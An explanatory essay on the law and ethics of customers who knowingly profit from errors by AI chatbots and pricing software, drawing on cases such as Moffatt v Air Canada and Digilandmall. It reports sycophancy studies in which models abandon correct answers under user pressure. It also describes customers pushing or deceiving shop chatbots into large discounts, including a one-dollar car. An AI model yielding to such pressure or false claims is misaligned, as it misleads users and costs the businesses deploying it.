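# When users knowingly profit from AI mistakes: law and ethics

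## What counts as knowingly exploiting an AI error?

Someone knowingly exploits an AI error when they recognise that a company's AI system has made a mistake in their favour and take the gain anyway. Companies use these systems to answer customers, process refunds, set prices, rank content and screen job applications. A chatbot might promise a refund that the company does not offer, for example, or a pricing program might list a television for far less than it is worth. Whether the person may keep the gain depends mostly on contract law, though other branches of civil law, and occasionally criminal law, can also apply. Whether they ought to keep it is a separate ethical question, on which people disagree a good deal.

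Much of this problem is older than AI, since shops have always mispriced goods and customers have always noticed. But a customer can now talk to the system that makes the mistake, and can sometimes prompt it to make one.

### Users, deployers and errors

A *user* is an ordinary person dealing with an AI system that someone else has put into service, such as a shopper, a passenger or a job applicant. The *deployer* is the company or person that put it into service. Legal texts don't always use these words this way. An earlier version of the European Union's AI Act used "user" for the organisation under whose authority the system runs, as Yesiltuna (2026) points out, but the final Act calls that organisation the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity.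 That definition does not cover the shopper, though the Commission's *Recital 13* page acknowledges that a system's use may affect people other than its deployer.

Deployers often use AI systems that others built. The AI Act calls whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name the "provider". In the United Kingdom, this distinction makes little difference to the customer. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law there, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it.

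An *error* is an output that the deployer did not intend and would have stopped if someone there had seen it in time. A clearance price that a shop chose and later regrets is not an error, and neither is a surprisingly generous answer that matches the shop's real policy.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws for states to adopt, came close to this idea in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under Article 8, when an automated system acts in a way that the party behind it could not reasonably have expected, the other party to the contract may not rely on that action if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected. The article is optional even for states that adopt the rest of the model law, the parties can agree otherwise, and a model law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

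Those two conditions are hard to apply to chatbots. The CMA warns businesses that some AI models "hallucinate" (produce fluent nonsense or falsehoods), so a business that has read the warning can hardly call every invented answer unforeseeable. An invented answer that the business did not want is an error in the ordinary sense, but it may still fall outside Article 8.

### How the errors arise

Some errors begin with bad data. Many online sellers use repricing software, which adjusts their prices automatically in response to what competitors charge. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated thread on Amazon's seller forum, one seller complains that Amazon's data feed wrongly added a shipping charge. The seller's repricing tool subtracted the charge from the price of the goods, and £6 items sold for 67p. An anonymous complaint is weak evidence of who was at fault, but the mechanism is clear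 enough. The software worked as designed, using a false number. Because it does this across a whole catalogue at once, the losses can be large. In December 2014, a software glitch caused UK businesses' stock on Amazon to sell for as little as a penny. Smith (2014), in *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell*, reported that some of them lost up to $30,000.

A chatbot that runs on a language model can make mistakes even when none of its data is wrong. The model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, based on its training and whatever the deployer has given it. If the deployer hasn't given it the shop's returns policy, it is likely to produce one typical of many shops, which the customer takes to be this shop's. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) describes a hypothetical order-tracking chatbot that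 promises several customers free international shipping, which the retailer doesn't offer. The model can also misread a figure it has been given, for instance by taking "1.000", which means a thousand in much of Europe, to mean one.

Users can also induce errors by persisting. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models changed their initial answers. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", which gives no information about the answer, models changed it 4–11% of the time. When the user insisted on something false, the rate rose to 15–34%. OpenAI's o3, the strongest reasoning model in the paper's single-turn tests, accepted false claims in 18% of trials.

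Sycophantic failures become more common as conversations get longer. *FIGS* (2026) used conversations with five user turns. In its baseline condition, 6% of the sycophantic failures occurred in the model's first reply and 31% in its last, whereas an even spread would put 20% in each. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since a model cannot give way to pressure before anyone has applied any.

Neither experiment involved shopping. *DRIP-R* (2026) comes closer, with simulated customers asking for refunds where the retailer's policy is ambiguous. AI agents with a "very helpful" persona refused significantly less often than agents with a "direct" one. The association between persona and refusals held in each of the four models, though it was modest (0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Together, these results make it plausible that a customer can get a discount from a shop's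 chatbot by arguing for an hour, and that a deployer who tells the chatbot to please people will see fewer refusals.

### Five customers and four kinds of conduct

Suppose an online shop sells a laptop for £1,000 and has a chatbot on its website. Ann asks the chatbot about returns, believes its false statement that they are free for 90 days, and buys the laptop. Ben sees the laptop on sale at £10, guesses that the price is a mistake and buys one. Cara sees the same price and buys 40 to resell. Dev argues with the chatbot for an hour until it gives him 80% off. Eve gets a discount by falsely telling the chatbot that she is the manager.

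Ann's conduct is *innocent reliance*, which means acting on an AI system's wrong statement while reasonably believing it. The passenger in the Air Canada ruling, whom the airline's chatbot misinformed about bereavement fares, also relied innocently. The belief must be reasonable as well as sincere, so a customer who sincerely believes a promise that no sensible person would believe is not relying innocently in this sense.

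Ben and Cara did not cause the £10 price, but they noticed it and took the gain, which is *passive taking*. In an unusually clear case in August 2026, the Australian supermarket chain Coles listed 24-packs of premixed Jack Daniel's and cola online at A$27, against a usual price of around A$130. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026), the Reddit post that spread the news included the words "I'm assuming it's a mistake?!" and urged readers to buy before the packs ran out "(or they notice)". The Los Angeles Times' *Wal-Mart pricing glitch sparks buying frenzy online* (2013) describes a buyer who spent $300 on $5,800 worth of goods after a technical error at Walmart cut many prices by more than 90%. The buyer hoped the order would go through and thought it "worth a try" if it did not. The press treated both episodes as ordinary pricing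 glitches and did not blame AI, but shoppers usually cannot tell what kind of software produced a wrong price.

Knowledge is hard to establish in cases of passive taking because buyers rarely say what they know. In November 2025 the Italian electronics chain MediaWorld offered its loyalty-card holders an iPad Air for €15 instead of €879. Customers ordered, paid and collected their tablets. Eleven days after the purchases, the company emailed buyers to say the price was clearly wrong and asked them either to return the device or to pay the full price less €150. An Italian consumer lawyer cited in heise's *Italy* thought that a reduction of almost 98% did not by itself prove that customers had recognised an error, because constant promotions (Black Friday was approaching) have left shoppers unsure what a normal price is. This argument has some force, since a person who sees one absurd price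 among many strange ones may buy without thinking much about it.

The law usually deals with this difficulty through *constructive knowledge*, which treats a person as knowing what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, for example, covers people who "could reasonably be expected to have known". So there are at least three states of mind to distinguish. A buyer may be sure of the mistake, may suspect it, as Ben does, or may not suspect it when a reasonable person would have.

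A customer may also learn of an error only after buying. A MediaWorld customer who honestly believed the €15 price was a promotion learned otherwise from the email, and keeping the tablet after that is a separate decision from buying it. PhoneArena polled its readers on what they would do in *Retailer sold M3 powered 13 inch iPad Air for low two digit price*. About 90% would ignore the company and keep the tablet, 6% would pay the higher price and 3% would return it. The exact percentages are consistent with a total of only 31 votes, and respondents had nothing at stake, so the poll is at most weak evidence of people's attitudes.

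Dev's conduct is *active inducement*, which means getting a system to make the error through persistence, argument or crafted messages. A crafted message, for example, got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe for one dollar. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells a British case much like Dev's, from a Reddit post of February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until it reached 80% and the chatbot generated a coupon code. The shop's ordering system would not accept the code. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The account is anonymous and comes from the shop's side, so the customer might tell it differently. Still, the rejected code is relevant to what the customer knew, since a customer whose code fails has some reason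 to wonder whether the discount is real.

Eve's conduct is *deception*, getting a system to act by telling it something false. Her discount depends on the chatbot having no way to check who she is, and doesn't require it to invent a policy or be worn down. Dev's hour of pleading, flattery and clever argument is inducement because he tells the chatbot nothing false. If he also claims falsely that a rival shop has offered him the same laptop for £200, that is deception.

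The four labels describe how the error came about and what the user believed, not how much the user gained. Ben and Cara therefore share a label even though their gains differed in size.

### Haggling, loopholes and tests

Hard bargainers do almost everything Dev did when they deal with human sales staff. Haggling is exploitation only if there is an error to exploit, and some deployers want their systems to bargain. Helms and colleagues mention chatbots that developers are building to negotiate contracts. If the laptop shop had allowed its chatbot to go down to 80% off, Dev would have struck a good bargain, however long he argued. But a customer normally cannot see the limit, so persistence alone is weak evidence that the customer knew of an error. Better evidence is anything that showed the customer that the shop would not have wanted the result, such as the size of the discount, a notice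 beside the chat window, or a code that the checkout rejects.

Using an *advertised loophole* is different again, because no system has misapplied the company's rule. Suppose a shop publishes a trade-in offer of £150 for any old laptop, and a customer buys a broken one for £20 to trade it in. The shop may not have thought of this, and it may regret the rule, but it wrote the rule and applied it as written. Some cases are harder to classify. During the Coles episode, according to *Down down* in the newsletter Pick and Scroll News, some shoppers took the mistaken price to Dan Murphy's, a rival liquor chain, which matched it. Dan Murphy's was applying its own policy, so from its side this looks like a loophole. But the price was still somebody's mistake, and a shopper who knew that was passing the mistake on to a second company.

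*Testing a system in good faith* lacks the other element, taking the gain. A user who asks a chatbot for a 99% discount out of curiosity, gets one, and then closes the window or tells the shop has caused an error but not profited from it. A user who accepts delivery is no longer just testing. The Walmart buyer's "worth a try" was a test of sorts, but that buyer placed a real order and hoped to receive the goods.

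### The basic legal vocabulary

A contract forms when one side makes an *offer*, a proposal that becomes binding if the other side agrees to it, and the other side gives its *acceptance*. Courts in England and the United States use the *objective test of agreement*, under which each side's words and conduct mean what a reasonable person would take them to mean, whatever that side privately thought. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of US law, an offer must "justify another person in understanding" that agreeing will conclude the bargain. In 1999, a federal court in New York rejected a claim to a Harrier jet based on a Pepsi television advertisement because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer of a jet.

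A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. For example, a seller commits negligent misrepresentation if it fails to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and a customer suffers a loss by relying on them. *Restitution* is the legal duty to give back a gain that one has no right to keep, and it can apply to a person who did nothing wrong. Both belong to *civil law*, which settles disputes between people or companies and usually ends in a payment or the return of goods. In *criminal law*, the state prosecutes and can punish with a fine or prison. The same act can lead to both a civil and a criminal case.

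## When does a chatbot's statement bind the company?

A customer's knowledge of a mistake matters only if the mistaken statement would otherwise have had legal effect. If companies were never bound by their chatbots' answers, Dev's 80% discount would be worthless even if he had obtained it honestly, and Ann could not hold the shop to its promise of free returns. Even a customer who suspects nothing can win only if the law treats the chatbot's statement as the company's own, which lawyers call *attribution*, and some rule of contract or tort gives that statement legal consequences.

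### Whose statement is it?

Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law deals only with attribution, meaning whose act an automated system's output is. If the parties have agreed on how to decide this, perhaps by joining a trading platform with rules on the matter, their agreement governs. Otherwise the article attributes the output to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide to the model law lists facts that help to identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. When a shop puts a chatbot on its website, nearly all these facts point to the shop, even if it rents the chatbot from a software firm. The shop may have a claim against that firm, but that doesn't affect the customer.

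Under Article 7, the shop need not have known about the conversation for the output to be attributed to it, and it cannot escape attribution merely because the output was unexpected. The article leaves the consequences of attribution to other law. The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the output. Article 8, the optional rule about customers who know better, is an exception to that principle.

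The United States has had a similar rule for much longer. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* page, such a program and an individual can form a contract. One way is for the individual to freely take an action, such as clicking "buy", that they have reason to know will make the program complete the deal. Under the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, even if nobody at the company intended anything at that moment. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so it too removes an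 objection without deciding who wins.

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had produced. The Canadian lawyer Sookman quotes the court's reasoning that a computer operates only on the information and directions of its human programmers. That describes software that applies fixed rules well, but it fits a language model less well, because no programmer chose the sentence that the customer reads. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on how to determine a company's state of mind in such cases, perhaps by looking at how the company designed and deployed the system. The group left the question to judges, who have not all agreed.

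### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. According to its answer, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on which the airline said it did not accept claims after travel.

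Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether passengers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The following February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

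The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided this one on written evidence alone. Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal ground for the claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a tort with five elements in Canadian law.

Negligent misrepresentation first requires a duty of care, which Rivers found in the relationship between a service provider and a consumer. The statement must also be untrue or misleading, and the airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot. The third element is negligence, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement, and Moffatt had no way of knowing that one part of the website was right and another wrong.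 Finally, the customer must have suffered a loss as a result, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

Air Canada's main defence was that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page, but it did not explain why that page deserved more trust or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Another defence relied on the airline's tariff, its published contract terms, but failed because the airline never submitted the relevant part. Air Canada also sought credit for a C$200 coupon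 it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Rivers refused because Moffatt had not accepted it.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The decision contains two slips of addition, both against Moffatt. On its own figures the difference is C$670.88.)

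Rivers compensated Moffatt for a loss caused by careless misinformation and did not enforce any promise made by the chatbot. People often describe the outcome as if the airline had to keep such a promise. Edelstein (2026), for instance, writes in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that Air Canada had "to honor a fare rebate". The award depended on both carelessness and loss. Neither would have mattered in a contract claim, where the question would have been whether the chatbot's statement was part of the bargain. A contract claim happened to lead to the same sum because the airline offered no evidence of the flights' market value, and Rivers took it to be the bereavement fare.

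The decision is also weaker authority than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal's rulings do not bind courts, and Sookman finds the reasoning on negligence thin. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody examined whether the airline had tested it properly. A better-prepared company might have shown that it had done so. Sookman also cites a later report that this chatbot did not use AI. If so, *Moffatt* applies the old rule about programmed machines, and a company whose chatbot runs on a language model could try to argue that its case is different.

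### The 100,000-yuan promise

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the company in a case where the software was certainly generative AI. In 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot app about university admissions and got false information about a campus. He tried to correct the app, but it kept affirming its answer. It then generated a statement that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for only 9,999 yuan, relying on a statement the app had generated after he caught the error. The fullest English account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at the firm King & Wood Mallesons.

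The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but the court had announced by 29 December 2025 that the ruling was in force. The judgment was not public when the CTILS account appeared, so the description below relies on lawyers' summaries.

The court first found that the promise did not express anyone's *intent*. An AI system is not a legal person in China and cannot make a binding declaration. UNCITRAL would agree on that point, but the court also refused to treat the promise as the company's. It held that the app was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and found no evidence that the company had used the app to convey a decision to pay compensation. On *reliance*, the court reasoned that the output of generative AI is inherently uncertain, so the man could not reasonably take such a statement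 as the company's commitment.

He had also claimed that the false information itself wronged him. The court classed the app as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault, and the court found that it was not. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but do not require every answer to be right, and no company could check replies to every question on every subject. This company had displayed conspicuous warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and had used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The man had also suffered no actual damage.

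On these accounts, the man's knowledge of the error did not decide the case. The court's reasoning on reliance would apply equally to someone who had believed the chatbot. If its test for intent applied to all chatbots, companies would almost never have to honour what their chatbots offer, because a company rarely uses one to pass on a decision it has already made. Article 7 of the model law avoids this result because its test depends only on who used the system, not on that person's state of mind.

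But there are good reasons not to extend the ruling that far. The court's finding on intent depended on the circumstances of the case, which differ from those of a shop's chatbot. The app answers anyone's questions about anything, and its provider was not selling university places. Air Canada's chatbot was meant to tell customers about the airline's own rules, which the airline knew and could have checked the answers against. The Hangzhou court's point about unpredictable questions on every subject has little force for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds.

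### German courts and machine-written answers

Attribution also came up in a German case about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. Two related publishers brought the case. When someone searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps. It also falsely linked the publishers to dubious companies. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of the interim injunction they sought.

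Under German law, ordinary search engines, which merely help people find what others have written, become liable only after someone notifies them of a manifest infringement (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google claimed the same treatment for its AI overviews. The court refused because the overview reworded and reordered the results and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, since Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

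Google also argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers against the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes complete sense on its own. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it. The court added that Google's argument undermined the product's usefulness, since a summary would save little time if users had to check every link behind it. Rivers had made much the same point about Air Canada's two webpages. Warnings may explain part of the difference from the Hangzhou case, since the Munich court found nothing in the overview to indicate that it might be unreliable.

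Google intends to appeal the ruling, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). On 1 June a Berlin court took the opposite view of AI search summaries in a trademark and unfair-competition case. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court reasoned that users understand the summaries as information drawn from other people's websites. Neither case involved a customer who relied on an answer, and neither court had to decide whether an AI system can commit its operator to a contract.

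A case from Hamm is closer to Ann's shop, because the chatbot was on the company's own website. Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment business, used it to answer visitors' questions. The chatbot described the two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine and in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles that neither held (Eckert 2026, *Liability for AI*). The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment. According to the judgment, the website had at some point advertised specialists among the company's employed doctors but had never described the directors as specialists, so the false claim seems to have come from the chatbot alone.

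On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected Aesthetify's defence that its chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. The judgment is not final, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Even the Berlin court's reasoning would not help Aesthetify much, because a visitor who asks a clinic's chatbot about the clinic's doctors has no reason to think the answer comes from somebody else's website.

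### The chatbot that overpaid for a BMW

In June 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported a case that did depend on an offer. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3, which needed expensive repairs, back to BMW Toronto, the dealership that had sold it to him. After he inquired online, the dealership's AI chatbot, "Quinn", texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* quotes a text saying the deal would leave him with "no money owing, and no cash back".

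Then an employee phoned to withdraw the offer. Quinn was a chatbot, and the dealership valued the car at about C$20,000. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealership would pay.

Giacomelli seems to have relied innocently. Quinn never identified itself as AI, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), so he can't be faulted for not allowing for hallucinations. The offer was about 36% too high, which is far from absurd for a used car. It exactly matched his loan, which might have seemed odd to a suspicious person, but a dealer who wants a car may well offer to clear the loan on it. The car site Jalopnik called it "quite a reasonable" offer in Hughes (2026), *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*.

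It is much less clear whether there was a contract, because Giacomelli asked for C$28,000 instead of accepting C$27,162.79. Ontario's used-car dealers' association (UCDA) argues in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* that this left him with nothing to accept. In contract law, a counter-offer rejects the original offer and replaces it with a new one, and the dealership then made clear that the C$27,162.79 was no longer available. On this view, Giacomelli would have been in the same position if Quinn had been human.

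The association leaves out Quinn's reply. According to The Autopian, Quinn allegedly answered that C$28,000 "sounds reasonable" and proposed that they "lock in today at 3:30". If that was an acceptance, it made the counter-offer a deal, at a higher price than the one the dealership later withdrew. Edelstein reports that a lawyer consulted by CBC thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place. But "lock in" is ambiguous, since people usually lock in something that is not yet fixed. The association also says that Ontario law requires a signed written contract and that Quinn was not registered with OMVIC, the province's regulator of vehicle sales, as a human salesperson must be. If it is right about the signed contract, Giacomelli would probably have lost regardless of what Quinn's texts meant. The association represents dealers, though, and no court has tested its arguments.

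The dealership paid anyway. It reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted at once. Shadbolt said that the dealership wanted to "do right" by him, while the dealers' association attributed the decision to bad press. Edelstein's headline describes the dealer as "forced to pay", but publicity was the only pressure on it. A customer whose case gets no press attention may well end up with the C$20,000. BMW Toronto now lets only human employees present buyback offers.

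### The argument from apparent authority

So far no court in these cases has held a company to a chatbot's offer as a contract. Hinojosa argues that courts could do so under existing agency law. A representative has *actual authority* to do whatever the company has allowed. A representative can also bind the company through *apparent authority*, when the company has led others to believe the representative had authority. Suppose a shop's manager privately forbids a sales assistant to give discounts, but the assistant offers a customer 10% off at the till. A customer who accepts can usually hold the shop to the discount, because the shop put the assistant there and the customer could not have known about the ban.

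Hinojosa applies this to chatbots. The company gives the chatbot its branding and an official customer-service role, and customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. The company also chooses whether to deploy the chatbot and how closely to monitor it, so it is best placed to prevent the harm. If it could disown the chatbot's promises, it would save on staff while its customers paid for the errors.

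One technical objection is that a chatbot cannot be an agent because it is neither a human nor a legal person. Helms and colleagues point out that at common law only human beings could make contracts. Statutes later extended this power to companies, but companies still act through human agents. Hinojosa replies that existing doctrine covers chatbots without making them legal persons, but doesn't explain how something that cannot be an agent can have an agent's authority.

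I think the better answer gives up the word "agent".

UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. On that view, a chatbot's statement is the company's own, just as a printed price list is, and the objective test of agreement applies to it directly, without agency law. Rivers took this approach in *Moffatt* when he called the chatbot part of the website.

Agency law still helps with the question of scope, which is the more serious difficulty for Hinojosa. A company that puts a chatbot in a customer-service window suggests that the chatbot may answer questions, but it is doubtful that this also suggests it may set prices. One reader commenting on The Autopian's article observed that the dealership staff who handle inquiries have no authority to value trade-ins either. Another pointed to a screenshot in which Quinn wrote that it would have the team review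 the car "for a value", which would suggest to a customer that someone with authority had approved the figure. In agency law, the customer's belief must come from something the company did, so an agent cannot create authority just by claiming to have it. If Quinn is only a tool, however, its statement about the team is the dealership's own, and Giacomelli's position improves.

Another objection, drawn from the Hangzhou court's view of reliance, is that everyone now knows chatbots make things up. That is a good reason to doubt a chatbot's account of medieval history or its promise of 100,000 yuan. But a shop that invites questions about its own policies, such as returns, has little ground to complain when customers believe its chatbot's answers, because the shop can give the chatbot the policies and customers will assume that it has.

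Hinojosa also considers the worry that liability will discourage companies from using AI, and replies that it will encourage them to use it carefully. A stronger version of the worry is that a chatbot can repeat an error to thousands of customers before anyone notices, while a sales assistant who misremembers a policy misleads only a few. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) concedes that AI systems sometimes make mistakes "on a larger scale" than people do. The cost could ruin a small business. But the editorial sensibly concludes that a system's authority "must match risk", so a chatbot may answer routine questions but not make binding purchase offers without human approval. Only the company can impose that limit in advance, as BMW Toronto eventually did.

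These arguments support holding companies to a chatbot's ordinary statements about their terms. They give less support to holding companies to prices a chatbot negotiated, unless the company has presented the chatbot as able to negotiate.

### Ann's case

Suppose the laptop shop's real limit for free returns is 30 days, not the 90 its chatbot gave Ann, and the shop refuses to take the laptop back on day 60.

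She should have little trouble showing that the chatbot's statement counts as the shop's. The shop put the chatbot on its own website to answer questions like hers, and the CMA's guidance to UK businesses supports the same conclusion. There is also little doubt that she reasonably relied on the statement, since some shops do offer 90 days and she had no reason to suspect a mistake. *Moffatt* is persuasive rather than binding in England, but its reasoning on both points is sound.

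The choice between tort and contract matters more to Ann than it did to Moffatt. If the laptop was worth the £1,000 she paid, the measure Rivers used, price paid minus market value, gives her nothing. She lost the right to change her mind, and only a contract claim protects that directly. She would argue that the chatbot's answer became a term of the sale, because a reasonable person who asks a shop about returns, gets a definite answer and then buys would take it as part of the deal. English law also allows buyers, in some circumstances, to undo a purchase they made because of a false statement, though they can lose that remedy if they delay.

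Ann should get her refund, and her best argument is based on contract law. Her case is harder if the checkout page showed the 30-day limit and she accepted it, because the company's terms might then override what its chatbot said. She also needs proof of what the chatbot told her, such as the screenshot Moffatt kept. The chatbot's answer must also have been believable. If it had promised free returns for ten years, a reasonable customer would have checked with a person before relying on it.

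## Can a customer keep a bargain known to be a mistake?

Unlike Ann, who believed what the chatbot told her, Ben suspects that the shop never meant to sell a £1,000 laptop for £10, and he buys it anyway. The shop has made a *unilateral mistake*, meaning that only one party to the contract was mistaken. Such a mistake usually doesn't release the seller from the contract. A shop that sets a low price because it misjudged the market can't cancel its sales when it finds out, and trade would be difficult if people could escape contracts by proving what they had privately meant. But courts make exceptions, and the oldest is for cases where the buyer knows about the mistake. Many sellers also have a term that lets them cancel obviously mispriced orders, though they can often cancel without one.

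### From mistake to remedy

In England and countries whose law derives from England's, the mistake must concern a *term* of the contract, such as the price. Suppose a dealer sells a painting for £50 without realising that a famous artist painted it. The dealer meant to charge £50, so a buyer who recognised the artist can generally keep the painting. If the dealer meant to charge £5,000 and left off two zeros, the mistake concerns the price itself.

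The court then considers whether the buyer knew of the mistake (actual knowledge) or only should have known of it (constructive knowledge).

The answer determines whether the contract is void, voidable, or binding on both sides despite the mistake. A *void* contract never existed in law, while a *voidable* contract is valid until the mistaken party has it set aside. The difference matters to third parties. Suppose Cara sells one of her 40 laptops to a friend who knows nothing about the pricing error. If her own purchase was void, she had no rights to pass on, and the friend may lose the laptop. If it was voidable, a court will take the friend's position into account before undoing her purchase.

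The leading English case is *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939). The sellers of some Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid about a third of the intended price. The buyer accepted and sued when the sellers did not deliver, but lost. Dealers normally sold these skins by the piece and the parties had negotiated on that basis, so the judge held that the buyer "must have known" of the mistake. That phrase could mean that the buyer actually knew, or only that he should have known. The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), read it as an inference that the buyer did know.

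### The S$66 printers

*Digilandmall* is the most useful case on online pricing errors because the buyers left a record of what they were thinking. On 8 January 2003, an employee of a company related to the online seller Digilandmall was working on a training template and accidentally changed live web pages. The change cut the listed price of a Hewlett Packard colour laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 and replaced its description with the number "55". Nobody at the company noticed until a prospective customer asked about the price on the morning of 13 January. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers.

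Digilandmall refused to honour any of the orders, and six friends sued. The trial court, the Singapore High Court (2004), found that they had ordered 1,606 printers in total. They would have paid about S$106,000 for goods normally priced at about S$6.2 million.

The first friend heard about the price in an online chat shortly after 1 a.m. The acquaintance who told him thought the seller had posted it by mistake, and said such printers sold for three or four thousand dollars. The friend hoped the seller had not "realised their error already", and said he would buy "as many as I can". He ordered 100. Later that night he emailed 54 friends and business associates, saying he did not know whether the price was an error and adding "No harm trying right?"

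Most of the others looked up the printer's normal price before ordering. One ordered 760 for himself and 330 for his brother, who had gone along with the plan when woken at about 3 a.m. and left the details to him. In court the friends argued that online sellers sometimes clear old stock at very low prices, and that wanting a profit is different from knowing about a mistake. The appeal judges agreed that a profit motive does not prove knowledge, but they treated it as evidence. They rejected the old-stock theory because outdated printers would not have brought in the huge profits the friends expected.

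The fourth friend had the best case. He had found the same price on a second website, and he phoned the seller later that morning to check his orders. The judges had "some slight reservation" about finding that he actually knew the price was a mistake. But he knew the two websites were related, so the second price proved little. The judges thought he should have waited until morning to order, and that the phone call confirmed he had had doubts.

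The trial judge had held that constructive knowledge of a mistake was enough to make a contract void. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the contract is void only if the buyer actually knew. If the buyer merely ought to have known, the contract stands unless the buyer also behaved improperly, in which case a court may set it aside. Deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake can be improper, but carelessly failing to notice one is not, because the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care.

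This middle category is narrower than it looks. The judges insisted that a buyer can act improperly only on the basis of facts the buyer knows, so the rule catches people who suspect a mistake and misses people who never think of one. The category of actual knowledge, on the other hand, is broader than it looks. It includes wilful blindness, and a court can find it when a buyer was "probably aware" of the error. (The same court later had to adapt these ideas to trades between computer programs, in *Quoine v B2C2*.)

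The law differs in other countries. Canadian courts have set contracts aside where the buyer snapped up an offer without knowing it was a mistake but ought to have known. In Australia, the High Court set aside a sale of about ten acres for $15,000 because the seller had thought the price was $15,000 an acre, and the buyer suspected a mistake of this kind and deliberately kept her from discovering it. In England, according to a leading textbook that the Singapore judges consulted, it was unclear whether it is enough that the buyer ought to have known.

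### When the buyer knows nothing

In 1975, the English Court of Appeal was unsympathetic to a landlord who had left a repair clause out of a lease without the tenant noticing. One judge asked why equity should "disrupt the transaction" if the tenant's conscience was clear.

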